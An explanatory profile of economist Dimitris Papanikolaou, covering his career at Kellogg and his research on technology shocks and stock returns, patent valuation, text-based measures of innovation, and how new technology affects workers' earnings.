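# Dimitris Papanikolaou: career and research on technology, asset prices and work

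## Who is Dimitris Papanikolaou, and how has his career developed?

Dimitris Papanikolaou is a finance economist who studies how new technology affects companies, investors and workers. He holds the John L. and Helen Kellogg chair in finance at the Kellogg School of Management, Northwestern University's business school in Evanston, Illinois. He is also a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit organization in the United States. On his home page, he says he studies the interaction between technological innovation and financial markets, as well as labor markets and the effect of AI on employment. A new technology can make a country richer on average and still leave some shareholders and workers worse off. In much of his research across these subjects, he tries to find out who loses and by how much.

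He trained in asset pricing, the study of why some investments earn higher average returns than others. The usual explanation is that investors want to be paid for bearing risk, but only certain kinds of risk. They can mostly eliminate the risk specific to one company by owning shares in many. But a stock that falls in a recession loses value when its owners are also losing jobs and savings, so they will hold it only if they expect to earn more on average. This extra average return is called the risk premium. It can be negative for an asset that pays off in bad times, because investors will accept a low return on something that works like insurance.

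Many of his studies first appeared as National Bureau of Economic Research working papers, which are drafts that the bureau's researchers circulate before a journal accepts them. The gap between draft and journal can be long, so an article's publication year is a poor guide to when he did the work. A study of patents that he wrote with three coauthors came out as a working paper in 2012 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2017. According to his page on RePEc, an index of economics research, "Winners and Losers" dates from 2013 and appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020 under the new title "Left Behind".

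### From Piraeus to MIT

Papanikolaou earned a bachelor's degree in banking and financial management from the University of Piraeus, in Greece, in 2000 and a master's in finance and economics from the London School of Economics in 2001. He then spent a year as a research analyst in the emerging markets group of Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. His CV lists no other job at a financial firm. In 2002 he entered the doctoral program at the MIT Sloan School of Management, where he received his PhD in financial economics in 2007.

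Papanikolaou's adviser was Leonid Kogan, who had moved from mechanics to finance and held a doctorate in each. Kogan also chaired his dissertation committee, according to Kogan's *Curriculum Vita*, and later became his most frequent coauthor. The 2007 dissertation, *Essays in capital markets*, contains three studies that have little in common beyond the questions of where risk comes from and why assets are mispriced.

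He wrote the opening chapter alone. In it he argues that advances in the equipment companies buy are a source of risk that stock prices reflect. Much of his later work on stock returns builds on this idea. In 2006, before he graduated, the chapter made him a finalist for the Lehman Brothers Fellowship for Research Excellence in Finance under the title "Investment Shocks and Asset Prices". Kogan had won the fellowship's first prize in 1998. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in August 2011.

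For another chapter he worked with Igor Makarov, also a student of Kogan's, on the common forces behind the returns of American industries. The underlying shocks cannot be identified from correlations between industries alone, because many different sets of shocks would produce the same correlations. Makarov and Papanikolaou therefore used heteroscedasticity, the tendency of returns to vary more at some times than at others. When one shock becomes more volatile and the rest do not, the correlations change in a way that helps to separate that shock from the others. They isolated four factors. The first represented demand across the economy, the second the gap between companies that make investment goods and those that make consumption goods, and the third the gap between cyclical and non-cyclical stocks. The fourth was consistent with changes in input prices. Together the factors accounted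 for differences in average return among 48 industry portfolios, which two standard models, the capital asset pricing model and the three-factor model of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, failed to do.

The remaining chapter, written with Jiro Kondo, is a theoretical study of arbitrageurs, traders who profit from wrong prices and, by trading, correct them. A trader who finds a mispriced asset may lack the money to exploit it fully. A bank that understands the strategy could supply the money, but it could also make the trade itself, and it cannot commit in advance to lend. The trader may therefore prefer to stay small, which leaves the mispricing uncorrected. A bank with enough of a reputation to protect can overcome the problem, but in Kondo and Papanikolaou's model the arrangement fails when the mispricing is largest, which is when correcting it would be most useful. More competition between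 banks makes the failure worse. The *Review of Finance* published their paper on the subject in 2015, eight years after the thesis.

### Kellogg

Kellogg hired Papanikolaou as an assistant professor in 2007, and he has stayed there since. He became an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2018, and has held his current chair since 2020. The NBER appointed him a faculty research fellow, its junior rank, in 2012 and a research associate in 2016. He has also been a research consultant to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago since 2019.

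In December 2026, *Dimitris Papanikolaou* in Kellogg Insight, the school's research magazine, also listed him as Chair of the Finance Department. His CV and the August version of his official faculty page don't mention the post, so he may have taken it up only recently. At Kellogg, he was previously director of graduate studies from 2013 to 2016 and faculty director of the full-time program from 2020 to 2023.

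Papanikolaou has been a co-editor of the *Journal of Financial Economics*, a leading finance journal, since 2021. His Kellogg School of Management faculty page still listed him in that role in August 2026. Earlier he was an associate editor of *Management Science*, the *Journal of Finance* and the *Review of Financial Studies*. He sat on the board of the Macro-Finance Society from 2017 to 2021, and his CV lists him as a director of the Foundation for Advancement of Research in Financial Economics, a consortium of finance academics and practitioners, from 2024 to 2026.

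He teaches business students Finance I, an introductory course on valuing factories, companies and securities, for which he won the Chairs' Core Teaching Award in 2023. He also teaches doctoral students asset pricing, including the theory that links financial markets to the rest of the economy and the statistical methods for testing it. Several of the doctoral students on his CV went straight to faculty posts at prominent business schools, including Marco Sammon (Harvard) and Tyler Muir (Yale). Menaka Hampole, whose first post was also at Yale, later became his coauthor.

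### The people he works with

Papanikolaou rarely publishes alone, and the changes in his subject are easiest to follow through the people he has worked with.

Kogan co-wrote eight of the 29 publications on Papanikolaou's CV, beginning with a short paper in 2010. They have written about stock returns, the value of patents and, later, workers' earnings. Kogan is still at MIT and is now a co-editor of the *Journal of Finance*, according to the American Finance Association's *Editorial Board*.

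Andrea Eisfeldt, of the UCLA Anderson School of Management, is his main collaborator on intangible capital, a company's non-physical productive assets, such as software, brands and know-how. Their joint work began by 2009 with organization capital, the know-how and ways of working that make a firm productive and are partly held by its key employees. They returned to intangible capital more broadly in 2022, in one paper with Edward Kim and another with Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly.

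Papanikolaou used patents to study inventions directly. In the 2017 study, he, Kogan, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman estimated how much individual patents were worth to the companies that owned them. Stoffman also worked with him on "Left Behind", a paper about inequality and the stock market. In a 2021 paper, Papanikolaou and Seru worked with Bryan Kelly and Matt Taddy on a second way to measure inventions, using the text of the patents.

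Lawrence Schmidt has been Papanikolaou's constant coauthor in his research on jobs. By 2017 Kogan was presenting a study with Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Jae Song on how innovation affects the growth of workers' incomes. In 2020 Papanikolaou and Schmidt wrote about which industries suffered most in the COVID-19 pandemic because their employees could not work from home. Bryan Seegmiller joined them and Kogan for a 2021 working paper that linked patents to occupations, and in 2023 Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt published an article on the method of comparing documents by their words. Hampole joined those three for "Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market", a 2025 working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has asked them to revise. The newest member of the group is Huben Liu, who coauthored a study of two centuries of technology and work.

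Until October 2017, the school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, filed every article about his research under finance. Since then it has used other headings, mostly economics and innovation, which is a rough sign of when his interests shifted. He still works on finance, though. His paper on risk premia and the labor market, with Schmidt, Maarten Meeuwis and Jonathan Rothbaum, combines his earlier and later interests and is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

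Outside this line of research, he has studied the shortage of novel drugs with Joshua Krieger and Danielle Li, the growing inequality of executive pay with Carola Frydman, and the effect of financial trouble on employment in the Great Depression with Frydman and Efraim Benmelech.

### Prizes

Papanikolaou's most important honors are two successive first prizes for the best paper in the *Journal of Finance*, the journal of the American Finance Association. Its associate editors vote each year on papers from the latest issues. Both of his prizes were for papers outside corporate finance, which has a separate prize. He shared the 2013 prize with Eisfeldt for "Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns", on why companies that depend on key employees earn higher returns. He shared the 2014 prize with Kogan for "Growth Opportunities, Technology Shocks, and Asset Prices", which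 connects the low average returns of fast-growing companies to technological change.

Nobody else has won first prize in this category of the American Finance Association's *Dimensional Fund Advisors Prizes* two years running, according to a list of winners that goes back to 1989. Kogan had already won in 2006 with other coauthors. Others close to Papanikolaou have since won for work done without him: his former student Muir in 2022, Crouzet and Eberly in 2023, and Schmidt in 2024.

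The association's list and Kellogg's faculty page date these prizes to 2013 and 2014, while his CV gives 2014 and 2015. The CV probably uses the years in which the prizes were announced. The Brattle Group, the consulting firm that pays for the corporate finance prizes, presents them at the association's meeting each January for papers from the previous year, and the journal runs both sets of prizes together. The Kellogg School of Management announced the second win in February 2015, in *Professor earns Journal of Finance best paper for second straight year*. The prize was then called the Smith Breeden or Amundi Smith Breeden Prize. It has since changed sponsor and is now the Dimensional Fund Advisors Prize, with a first prize of $25,000.

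His research has also won prizes from investment professionals. PanAgora Asset Management gave him second place in its Crowell Memorial Prize in 2008 and again in 2013, the second time for the patent study with Kogan, Seru and Stoffman, which a journal published four years later. In 2011, the Q-Group awarded second place in its Roger F. Murray Prize to a paper he wrote with Andrew Ang and Mark Westerfield on how to invest when some assets are hard to sell. The drug study with Krieger and Li won best-paper awards at the Red Rock finance conference in 2017 and the London Business School summer finance symposium in 2018.

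## How does new technology affect stock returns?

In his research on stock returns, Papanikolaou mostly tries to explain why growth stocks have earned less than value stocks. A growth stock is expensive relative to the company's book value, which is the value of its equity in its accounts, usually because investors expect the company to expand. A value stock is cheap relative to book value. In *Investment Shocks and Asset Prices* (2011), Papanikolaou sorted American stocks into ten groups by the ratio of market price to book value, using returns from 1962 to 2008. Compared with a risk-free asset, the most expensive group earned 3.9% a year more and the cheapest group earned 10% a year more. This gap of about six percentage points, called the value premium, was larger than the extra return that the stock market as a whole earned over the risk-free asset.

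The capital asset pricing model cannot explain the value premium. In that model, a stock earns a high average return only if it moves strongly with the whole market, but the value stocks moved with the market no more than the growth stocks did. If the value premium is a reward for risk, it must be for a risk other than exposure to the market.

### Cheaper equipment as a risk

Papanikolaou proposes that stock returns are affected by investment-specific technology shocks, which are advances that make new equipment cheaper or better but leave existing equipment no more productive. A faster computer chip, for example, doesn't make a company more productive until the company buys new computers.

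An advance in equipment technology lets people consume more in the long run, once the new equipment is running. But the economy must first move workers and resources from making consumer goods to making equipment, so people consume less for a while. An extra dollar is worth most to them during that time, which is when a stock that rises with equipment technology pays off. The technology shock therefore has a negative risk premium.

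This argument depends on what people prefer. It holds if they dislike uneven consumption over time more than they dislike risk. People who are happy to wait but very averse to risk might welcome the same advance, because it promises them a richer future, and the premium could then be positive. Papanikolaou assumed that people are reluctant to postpone consumption, in line with earlier estimates for stockholders, and only mildly averse to risk. He then used stock returns to check the sign. In his model,

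average return above the risk-free rate = (*b*<sub>A</sub> × exposure to general productivity) + (*b*<sub>Z</sub> × exposure to equipment technology)

where *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>Z</sub> are the prices that investors put on the two risks. The first is positive. If the second is negative, stocks that rise with better equipment should earn less on average.

Economists can't observe shocks to equipment technology directly, so they usually infer them from the price of equipment, but properly quality-adjusted prices are published only once a year. Papanikolaou compared the stock returns of companies that make investment goods with those of companies that make consumption goods. In his model, a rise in general productivity helps both equally, while better equipment technology helps the makers of investment goods more. The gap between the two returns therefore tracks the technology shock,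 and economists can measure it every week. As expected, in quarterly data from 1951 to 2008, investment and hours worked rose when investment-goods makers did relatively well on the stock market, while consumption and the price of equipment fell.

Investment-goods makers earned 1.4 percentage points a year less than consumption-goods makers, which suggests that the premium is negative. Papanikolaou also sorted stocks by how closely they had followed the gap in returns between the two industries. The tenth that followed it least earned 6.5% a year above the risk-free rate, while the tenth that followed it most earned 4.4%. The stocks that followed it most should have earned more, because they moved more with the market.

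His evidence on value and growth stocks is weaker. Growth stocks were more exposed to the shock, but the difference between the two extreme groups was not statistically significant at the 5% level on either of his measures. When he set the model's parameters to resemble the American economy, it produced a value premium of at most 1.9 points, less than a third of the premium in the data.

In 2005, Lu Zhang set out a rival theory with only one source of risk. In it, value companies own a lot of factories and equipment that they cannot easily get rid of, so they become riskier than growth companies in recessions. Papanikolaou replied that if the market were the only common risk, removing its influence should leave value and growth stocks with nothing in common. When he did this, allowing each group's sensitivity to the market to change every year, one common force still explained 60% of the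 remaining variation. Clementi and Palazzo later raised a separate problem for Zhang's theory in *Investment and the Cross-Section of Equity Returns* (2015). Large public companies do sell off their least productive assets when business is bad, which reduces the risk to their shareholders and the return those shareholders are likely to demand.

### Growth opportunities

In *Growth Opportunities, Technology Shocks, and Asset Prices*, Kogan and Papanikolaou (2014) applied the idea to individual companies. They divided a firm's value into the value of its assets in place, which are the projects it already runs, and the value of its growth opportunities, which are the investments it has yet to make. Cheaper equipment mainly raises the value of growth opportunities, because the firm has not yet bought the equipment for them.

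Suppose a shock raises the value of growth opportunities by 20% and cuts the value of assets in place by 5%. A firm with 40% of its value in growth opportunities and 60% in assets in place gains 5% (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5). A firm with 10% in growth opportunities and 90% in assets in place loses 2.5% (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5). If investors want insurance against the shock, they will pay more for the first firm and accept a lower average return on it.

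The loss on assets in place comes from the 2011 model, in which the prospect of more equipment in the future makes existing equipment less valuable. The 2014 model is simpler and leaves assets in place unaffected, so the two firms would gain 8% and 2%. In that model,

exposure to the shock = [*α* / (1 − *α*)] × (growth opportunities / firm value)

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well a project's output keeps up as the firm puts more capital into it. Since *α* is the same for every firm, a firm with four times the share of growth opportunities has four times the exposure.

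Company accounts do not list growth opportunities, so Kogan and Papanikolaou used this formula to infer them from a stock's exposure. They measured this exposure for each firm and year by estimating how strongly the firm's weekly returns moved with the gap between the returns of investment-goods and consumption-goods makers. Their sample ran from 1964 to 2008 and left out investment-goods makers, financial companies and utilities. The firms with high exposure looked like growing companies. The top tenth spent 6.0% of sales on research and development, compared with 1.4% for the bottom tenth.

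The most direct test uses companies' investment rather than their stock returns. If exposure measures growth opportunities, highly exposed firms should invest more when equipment technology improves, and they did. After a one-standard-deviation rise in the stocks of investment-goods makers relative to others, the most exposed fifth of firms raised their investment rate by 0.18 standard deviations and the least exposed fifth by 0.05. The pattern was stronger among firms with credit ratings, which can borrow more easily, so it probably does not just reflect which companies are short of money.

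The value premium in their sample was 5.4% a year, and their model produced 4.3%. This was a much closer match than in 2011, but they had chosen the price of technology risk partly to match the returns of value stocks. In a stricter test, they fixed this price at what investors had earned on investment-goods makers relative to consumption-goods makers. The model then did only moderately better than the capital asset pricing model at explaining the returns of value and growth stocks, with squared errors of 0.43% against 0.65%.

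The main objection comes from Lorenzo Garlappi and Zhongzhi Song's *Can Investment Shocks Explain the Cross Section of Equity Returns?* (2017). Using two macroeconomic measures of the shock and one based on stock returns, they found that exposure to it could not explain the value premium between 1964 and 2012. From 1930 to 2012, one of the macroeconomic measures did explain a sizable part of the value premium. Their estimates of the shock's risk premium also varied with the sample period, data frequency, stocks studied and statistical method. The 1964–2012 sample is nearly the same as Kogan and Papanikolaou's, so a difference in period is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement. The stricter 2014 test had already pointed to the same weakness.

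In their next paper, *Investment Shocks and Asset Prices: An Investment-Based Approach*, Garlappi and Song (2020) used companies' investment to estimate their exposure to the shock. They found that value firms were more exposed than growth firms, the reverse of what Papanikolaou's explanation requires, and suggest that errors in measuring the shock may have produced the earlier results. If they are right, a negative premium on the shock would make value stocks earn less than growth stocks, and the value premium would need another explanation.

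### Employees who can leave

Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou (2013), in *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that companies with a lot of organization capital are riskier for their shareholders because skilled employees, unlike machines, can leave.

Organization capital is hard to measure because it mostly does not appear on a balance sheet. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou estimated it from selling, general and administrative expenses, an item in company accounts that includes white-collar wages, training, consulting and information technology. They treated this spending as an investment that wears out over time. Each year they took the previous year's stock, subtracted 15% for depreciation and added the new spending, after adjusting it for inflation:

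*O*<sub>t</sub> = 0.85 × *O*<sub>t−1</sub> + (spending in year *t* / consumer price index)

With no inflation, a firm that starts the year with $100 million of organization capital, loses 15% of it to depreciation and spends $20 million ends with $105 million. US government statisticians used the same depreciation rate for research and development, and the results held for rates between 10% and 50%. Some of this spending surely builds no lasting know-how, and accounting practices differ between industries, so Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou ranked each firm only against others in its own industry.

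In Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's model, key employees can take part of a firm's know-how to a new company. To keep them, shareholders must offer at least what they could earn there, which depends on how efficient new companies are. When someone finds a better way to organize a business, the employees' pay rises and shareholders keep less of what the firm's know-how earns. If the new way is good enough, the employees leave anyway. Investors cannot avoid this risk by owning many stocks, because the improvement raises the value of leaving at many companies at once. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou also argue that reorganizing businesses uses up resources at first, so shareholders take these losses when they can least afford them and demand a higher average return in exchange. Owners of growth stocks are in the opposite position, because those stocks gain from new technology.

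Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou studied 5,917 firms from 1970 to 2008. Stocks of the fifth with the most organization capital relative to assets returned 4.7% a year more than those of the fifth with the least. The gap was 5.9% after adjusting for the market, company size and the difference between value and growth stocks, so the value premium does not explain it.

The return gap alone does not show that employees' ability to leave causes it. The model reproduces the gap, but Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou chose the price of this risk so that it would. For more specific evidence, they checked the annual reports of 50 randomly chosen firms with the most organization capital and 50 with the least. They found that 48% of the first group listed the loss of key personnel as a risk, compared with 20% of the second. Executive pay across the economy also tended to rise in the year after stocks with a lot of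 organization capital had done relatively badly, which makes sense if shareholders lose out when executives get better outside offers. *Organization Capital, Labor Market Flexibility and Stock Returns Around the World* (2015) extends the return result to 20 rich countries. The link was stronger in countries with more flexible labor markets, where employees can presumably change jobs more easily.

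### Insurance against being left behind

The 2011 explanation of the value premium requires consumption to fall when equipment technology improves, but Papanikolaou and his coauthors later acknowledged that the evidence for this is mixed. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) proposes a different reason for investors to fear new technology, that most of the gains may go to other people.

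In Kogan and colleagues' model, a person with an idea for a new project sells it to a company, and the two bargain over its value. The model's inventors include startup founders, venture capitalists, executives and highly skilled employees, as well as inventors in the ordinary sense. Kogan and colleagues estimate that inventors keep about 77% of a new project's net value, but the standard error is 39 percentage points, so the estimate is very imprecise. If it is roughly right, even an investor who owns shares in every company misses most of the gain from innovation. The investor also cannot buy a stake in future inventions directly, because people cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet.

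New projects compete with old ones and reduce their profits, so an investor whose portfolio is full of established companies loses money. In the model, a household has only about a 0.13% chance each year of coming up with a valuable idea, so a wave of innovation makes a few households much richer and leaves most with a smaller share of the country's wealth. Kogan and colleagues also assume that people care how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a household can feel worse off even if it consumes more than before.

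Growth stocks offer investors some protection against being displaced by new technology. Companies with many growth opportunities acquire the new ideas and keep part of the gain, so their shares rise when those of established companies fall. Investors therefore accept a lower average return on growth stocks and require a higher one on value stocks, which lose money when that displacement happens.

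The model produces a value premium of 6.3% a year, compared with 6.5% in the data. Kogan and colleagues chose its parameters partly to match this figure, so the close fit is a weak test of the model. The fit became worse when they removed any one of three assumptions, which is more informative. These assumptions are that some technology requires new equipment, that nobody can trade claims on future ideas, and that people care about relative consumption. The concern for relative consumption has to be strong, and its estimated weight in people's preferences is more than 80%.

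Another possible explanation is that investors get carried away by exciting companies and overpay for growth stocks. The 2014 model cannot rule this out, because it assumes a price for technology risk, and enthusiasm could produce the same pattern of returns. "Left Behind" derives the price from what households gain and lose. This gives a reason why investors would fear the risk, but enthusiasm could still play a part.

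Kogan and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the returns they had used to fit the model. They measured innovation by the value of new patents, estimated from stock prices, relative to the value of the stock market. Between 1933 and 2008, value stocks tended to do worse than growth stocks when this measure rose, with a correlation of −0.34 over one year and −0.52 over three. This supports the view, disputed by Garlappi and Song, that growth stocks gain more from new technology. It does not rely on equipment prices or the comparison between industries. The effect also appears in company profits. When other firms in the same industry innovated more, value firms' profits fell over the following year, and growth firms' profits fell by about a third as much.

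## How did he measure inventions, and what did they do to workers?

In Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?*, Papanikolaou said that people attribute differences in productivity to innovation, yet "we don't have great measures of those things." He and his coauthors have tried to build better measures from patents.

A patent describes a new invention and has a date and usually an owner, so the simplest measure of innovation is the number of patents granted each year. But a count gives every patent equal weight, although most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The count can also rise because the law changes or the patent office gets more resources, even if inventors are no more productive.

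### What a patent is worth to its owner

In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used stock prices to estimate the value of 1.8 million US patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. They define value as the profit the patent's owner can expect from having a monopoly on the invention. This can differ a lot from the invention's scientific value, since a patent on a minor advance may be very good at keeping competitors out.

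The US patent office grants patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day, so that is when investors learn that an application has succeeded. Kogan and colleagues took the return on the patenting company's stock from that Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the return on the whole market. They chose three days because trading in the stock is slightly heavier than usual just after a grant.

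Most of what remains is still noise, because other news about the company also moves the price. To remove it, they assumed that a patent can only add value, while other news is equally likely to raise or lower the price. They then compared how much stocks move around grants with how much they move at other times, and estimated that patents account for only about 1.45% of the variation in returns around a grant.

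The next correction is for what investors already expected. The patent office approved about 56% of applications in the 1990s. If investors thought a patent had a 56% chance, the stock price already included 56% of its value, and the grant added only the other 44%. Kogan and colleagues therefore divided by 0.44, which is the same as multiplying by 2.27. When a company received several patents on one day, they divided the total equally among them. The full formula is

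patent value = [1 / (1 − *p*)] × (1 / *N*) × *E*[*v* | *R*] × *M*

where *p* is the 56% chance of approval, *N* is the number of patents the company received that day and *M* is its stock market value the day before. *E*[*v* | *R*] is the part of the return *R* that they attribute to the patents:

*E*[*v* | *R*] = *δR* + √*δ* × *σ* × *φ*(*z*) / [1 − *Φ*(*z*)], with *z* = −√*δ* × *R* / *σ*

Here *δ* is 0.0145, *σ* is the typical size of the noise in the company's returns, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

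Suppose a company worth $1 billion receives two patents on a Tuesday, its stock beats the market by 2% through Thursday, and the noise in its three-day returns has a standard deviation of 4%. The first term of the filter is 0.03% (0.0145 × 2%) and the second is 0.37%. They add up to 0.40% of the company's value, which is about $4 million for both patents, or $2 million each. Multiplying by 2.27 gives a value of about $4.5 million per patent.

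If the stock had lagged the market by 2% instead, the formula would still have valued each patent at about $4.2 million. For ordinary price movements, the estimate depends much more on the company's size and the volatility of its stock than on that week's price change. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a 2001 IBM patent on a system for reserving the toilet on an airplane. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top fifth for its year, but IBM eventually stopped paying to renew it. They say their method would rate it as having little value because the stock fell slightly after the grant. But the formula filters out so much of the price movement that a slight fall would make little difference by itself.

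The grant dates do contain some information. Kogan and colleagues compared patents that the same company received in the same year, and found that those with higher estimated values later received more citations. The link was clear but tiny, at about 0.1% more value for one extra citation. When they repeated the test 500 times, giving every patent a random grant date within its year, the link averaged zero.

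The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the average one $10.4 million, while the top 1% were worth more than $121 million each. Kogan and colleagues concede that these values look a bit high. In a survey of European inventors, about 68% of patents had a minimum selling price below €1 million. Kogan and colleagues mainly wanted the values for comparing companies, and an error that inflated every patent's value equally would not affect those comparisons.

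### Innovators and their competitors

To compare companies, Kogan and colleagues added up the value of each company's new patents for the year and divided the total by its assets. They then followed each company's growth for five years, using data from 1950 to 2010. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in innovation, either by the company itself or by other companies in its industry.

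| Change over five years | Company innovates more | Competitors innovate more |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | +4.6% | −3.8% |
| Output | +3.2% | −5.1% |
| Capital | +3.8% | −3.8% |
| Employees | +2.5% | −2.7% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | −1.7% |

Economists call this creative destruction, in which new products and methods make some companies grow at the expense of others. When Kogan and colleagues weighted patents by citations instead, the innovators' gains were smaller and the competitors' losses disappeared. They argue that citations reflect scientific value, and that competitors can learn from good science. Patent value, the measure used in "Left Behind", also includes profits that a company takes from its competitors.

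Because patent value depends heavily on a company's size, a high share price might produce these results by itself. Kogan and colleagues checked this by dividing patent value by the company's stock market value instead of its assets, and the estimates shrank by about a third. They also warn that the results are correlations, because a company that is growing fast for other reasons may spend more on research. To partly address this, they used differences in state tax credits for research, which change the cost of innovation, and found the same pattern with larger effects.

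### Breakthroughs in the text

Stock prices can't be used to value inventions by private companies, universities or the government, or any invention from before the 1920s. Citations are also of limited use for older inventions, because the patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had 10 citations by March 2018, the earliest from 1956, while a five-year-old's 2002 patent on a way of swinging on a swing had 11 by June 2018.

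*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) uses the text of patents instead. It treats a patent as important if its wording is unlike that of earlier patents and similar to that of later ones. It covers more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010.

They scored the similarity of two patents from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. Distinctive words count for more than common ones, but a word that is common now may once have been new. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent on an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which thousands of later patents repeated. A standard method would treat the phrase as ordinary and miss what was new about Tesla's patent. Kelly and colleagues therefore judged how common a word was by looking only at patents granted before the older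 of the two they were comparing. They then calculated

importance = (total similarity to patents of the next 10 years) / (total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years)

A 1990 General Motors patent on an alternating-current ignition system resembles many later patents but also many earlier ones, so it scores lower than Tesla's. Kelly and colleagues subtracted each year's average score, to allow for changes in language, and classed the top 10% of all patents as breakthroughs.

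The number of breakthrough patents per person rose in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone, electric lighting and improvements to railroads. Plastics and other chemicals were prominent in the second, from 1920 to 1935. The third, which included computing, genetics and telecommunications, began in 1985 and was still going when the data ended. The total number of patents per person was roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, so it doesn't show the first two waves.

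As a check, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 patents that historians and others regard as important. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by text and 54% by citations. Much of the text measure's advantage comes from the years before 1947. When they adjusted for each patent's year, the figures were 78% and 75%.

The text method also misses some important inventions, including pasteurization and Morse code, which it put in the bottom fifth. It can miss an invention that took more than ten years to catch on, or one whose patent was scanned badly. It may also overrate patents in a field where companies suddenly start patenting more, as they did in software. Because it needs ten years of later patents, it cannot identify this year's breakthroughs. Patent value is in dollars and is available as soon as the patent is granted, but it leaves out benefits to anyone except the owner.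 Neither measure covers unpatented inventions.

The two measures are only weakly related, partly because they are meant to measure different things. Among patents that one company received in the same year and field, those at the 90th percentile of importance were estimated to be worth less than 0.5% more than those at the median. Papanikolaou and his coauthors used the text-based measure to study workers.

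### Matching patents to tasks

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied what happens to people whose work resembles a new technology. The results below come from the paper's November 2025 revision.

They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether each task in the US government's descriptions of occupations was routine, meaning that a machine could do it by following explicit rules. GPT-4 classed 62% of tasks as routine. According to Kogan and colleagues' slides for an earlier version, it classed 15% as non-routine and 22% as mixed, and they counted the mixed tasks as non-routine. The share of routine tasks in each occupation had a correlation of 0.81 with an older measure that economists built without AI.

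Next they compared the text of each breakthrough patent with an occupation's routine tasks and, separately, with its non-routine tasks. Patents and job descriptions use different vocabularies, so counting shared words would not work well. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar numbers. They kept only the closest fifth of the matches and set the rest to zero. For each occupation, industry and year, they then calculated

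exposure to labor-saving technology = (routine share of tasks) × log(1 + total similarity of that year's breakthrough patents to the routine tasks)

counting only patents granted to companies in that industry. Exposure to labor-augmenting technology, which helps workers do their jobs, is the same calculation for non-routine tasks.

The method can classify the same patent as a help to some workers and a substitute for others. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, is closest to the non-routine tasks of biochemists and the routine tasks of laboratory technicians, so it counts as a help to biochemists and a substitute for technicians.

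This assumes that technology replaces people in routine tasks and assists them in the others. In the economic model behind it, cheaper equipment has two effects. Employers use equipment in place of workers, but the task also becomes cheaper, so they want more of it done. Pay for the task falls if the first effect is larger, which happens when *ν*, the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labor, is greater than *ψ*, the elasticity of demand for the task. Kogan and colleagues could match their results with *ψ* at 1.2 and *ν* at 1.7 for routine tasks and 0.9 for non-routine ones.

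They tested the assumption on census data by comparing jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure with jobs at the median. Higher exposure to labor-saving technology was associated with a 3.9% fall in employment over ten years and a 4.6% fall in total pay. For labor-augmenting technology, higher exposure was associated with an 8.3% rise in employment and a 9.1% rise in total pay. The labels therefore seem right for occupations as a whole.

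### Good for the occupation, bad for the people in it

Average pay in an occupation can hide what happens to individuals. If the lowest-paid clerks lose their jobs, clerks' average pay goes up. Kogan and colleagues avoided this problem by linking a government survey that records people's occupations to their Social Security earnings records. They could then follow people who changed employer or occupation. The data contain about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55, from 1981 to 2016. The researchers compared people of similar age and past earnings who worked in the same industry but a different occupation, or in the same occupation but a different industry.

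Incumbent workers, the people already in the occupation, lost from both kinds of technology. Moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile reduced their earnings over the next five years by 2.1% for labor-saving technology and 1.3% for labor-augmenting technology. (The paper's text gives larger losses, of 2.2% to 2.9% and 1% to 1.7%, which do not match its own table of results.)

So a technology can increase demand for an occupation and still hurt the people already working in it, probably because the new tools require new skills and expertise with the old ones is worth less. People entering jobs with high exposure to labor-augmenting technology earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar incumbents had earned before. The evidence on entrants is less certain because the sample is small and people choose which jobs to enter.

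Differences among incumbent workers support the same explanation. Kogan and colleagues lacked full work histories, so they used age and pay as signs of a worker's experience and skill with the existing technology. They compared each worker's pay with that of others in the same occupation and industry.

| Change in incumbents' earnings over five years | Labor-saving | Labor-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
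| Aged 25–35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| Highest-paid 5% | −2.6% | −4.6% |
| No college degree | −2.0% | −1.0% |
| College degree | −2.4% | −1.6% |

Labor-saving technology hurt every group of workers by a broadly similar amount, and it affected office workers as well as factory workers. Labor-augmenting technology had no measurable effect on the youngest workers, and its effect on the lowest-paid quarter was not statistically significant. The highest-paid 5% lost more from it than any group lost from labor-saving technology. The results were similar when Kogan and colleagues divided tasks by how much experience they require instead of by whether they are routine.

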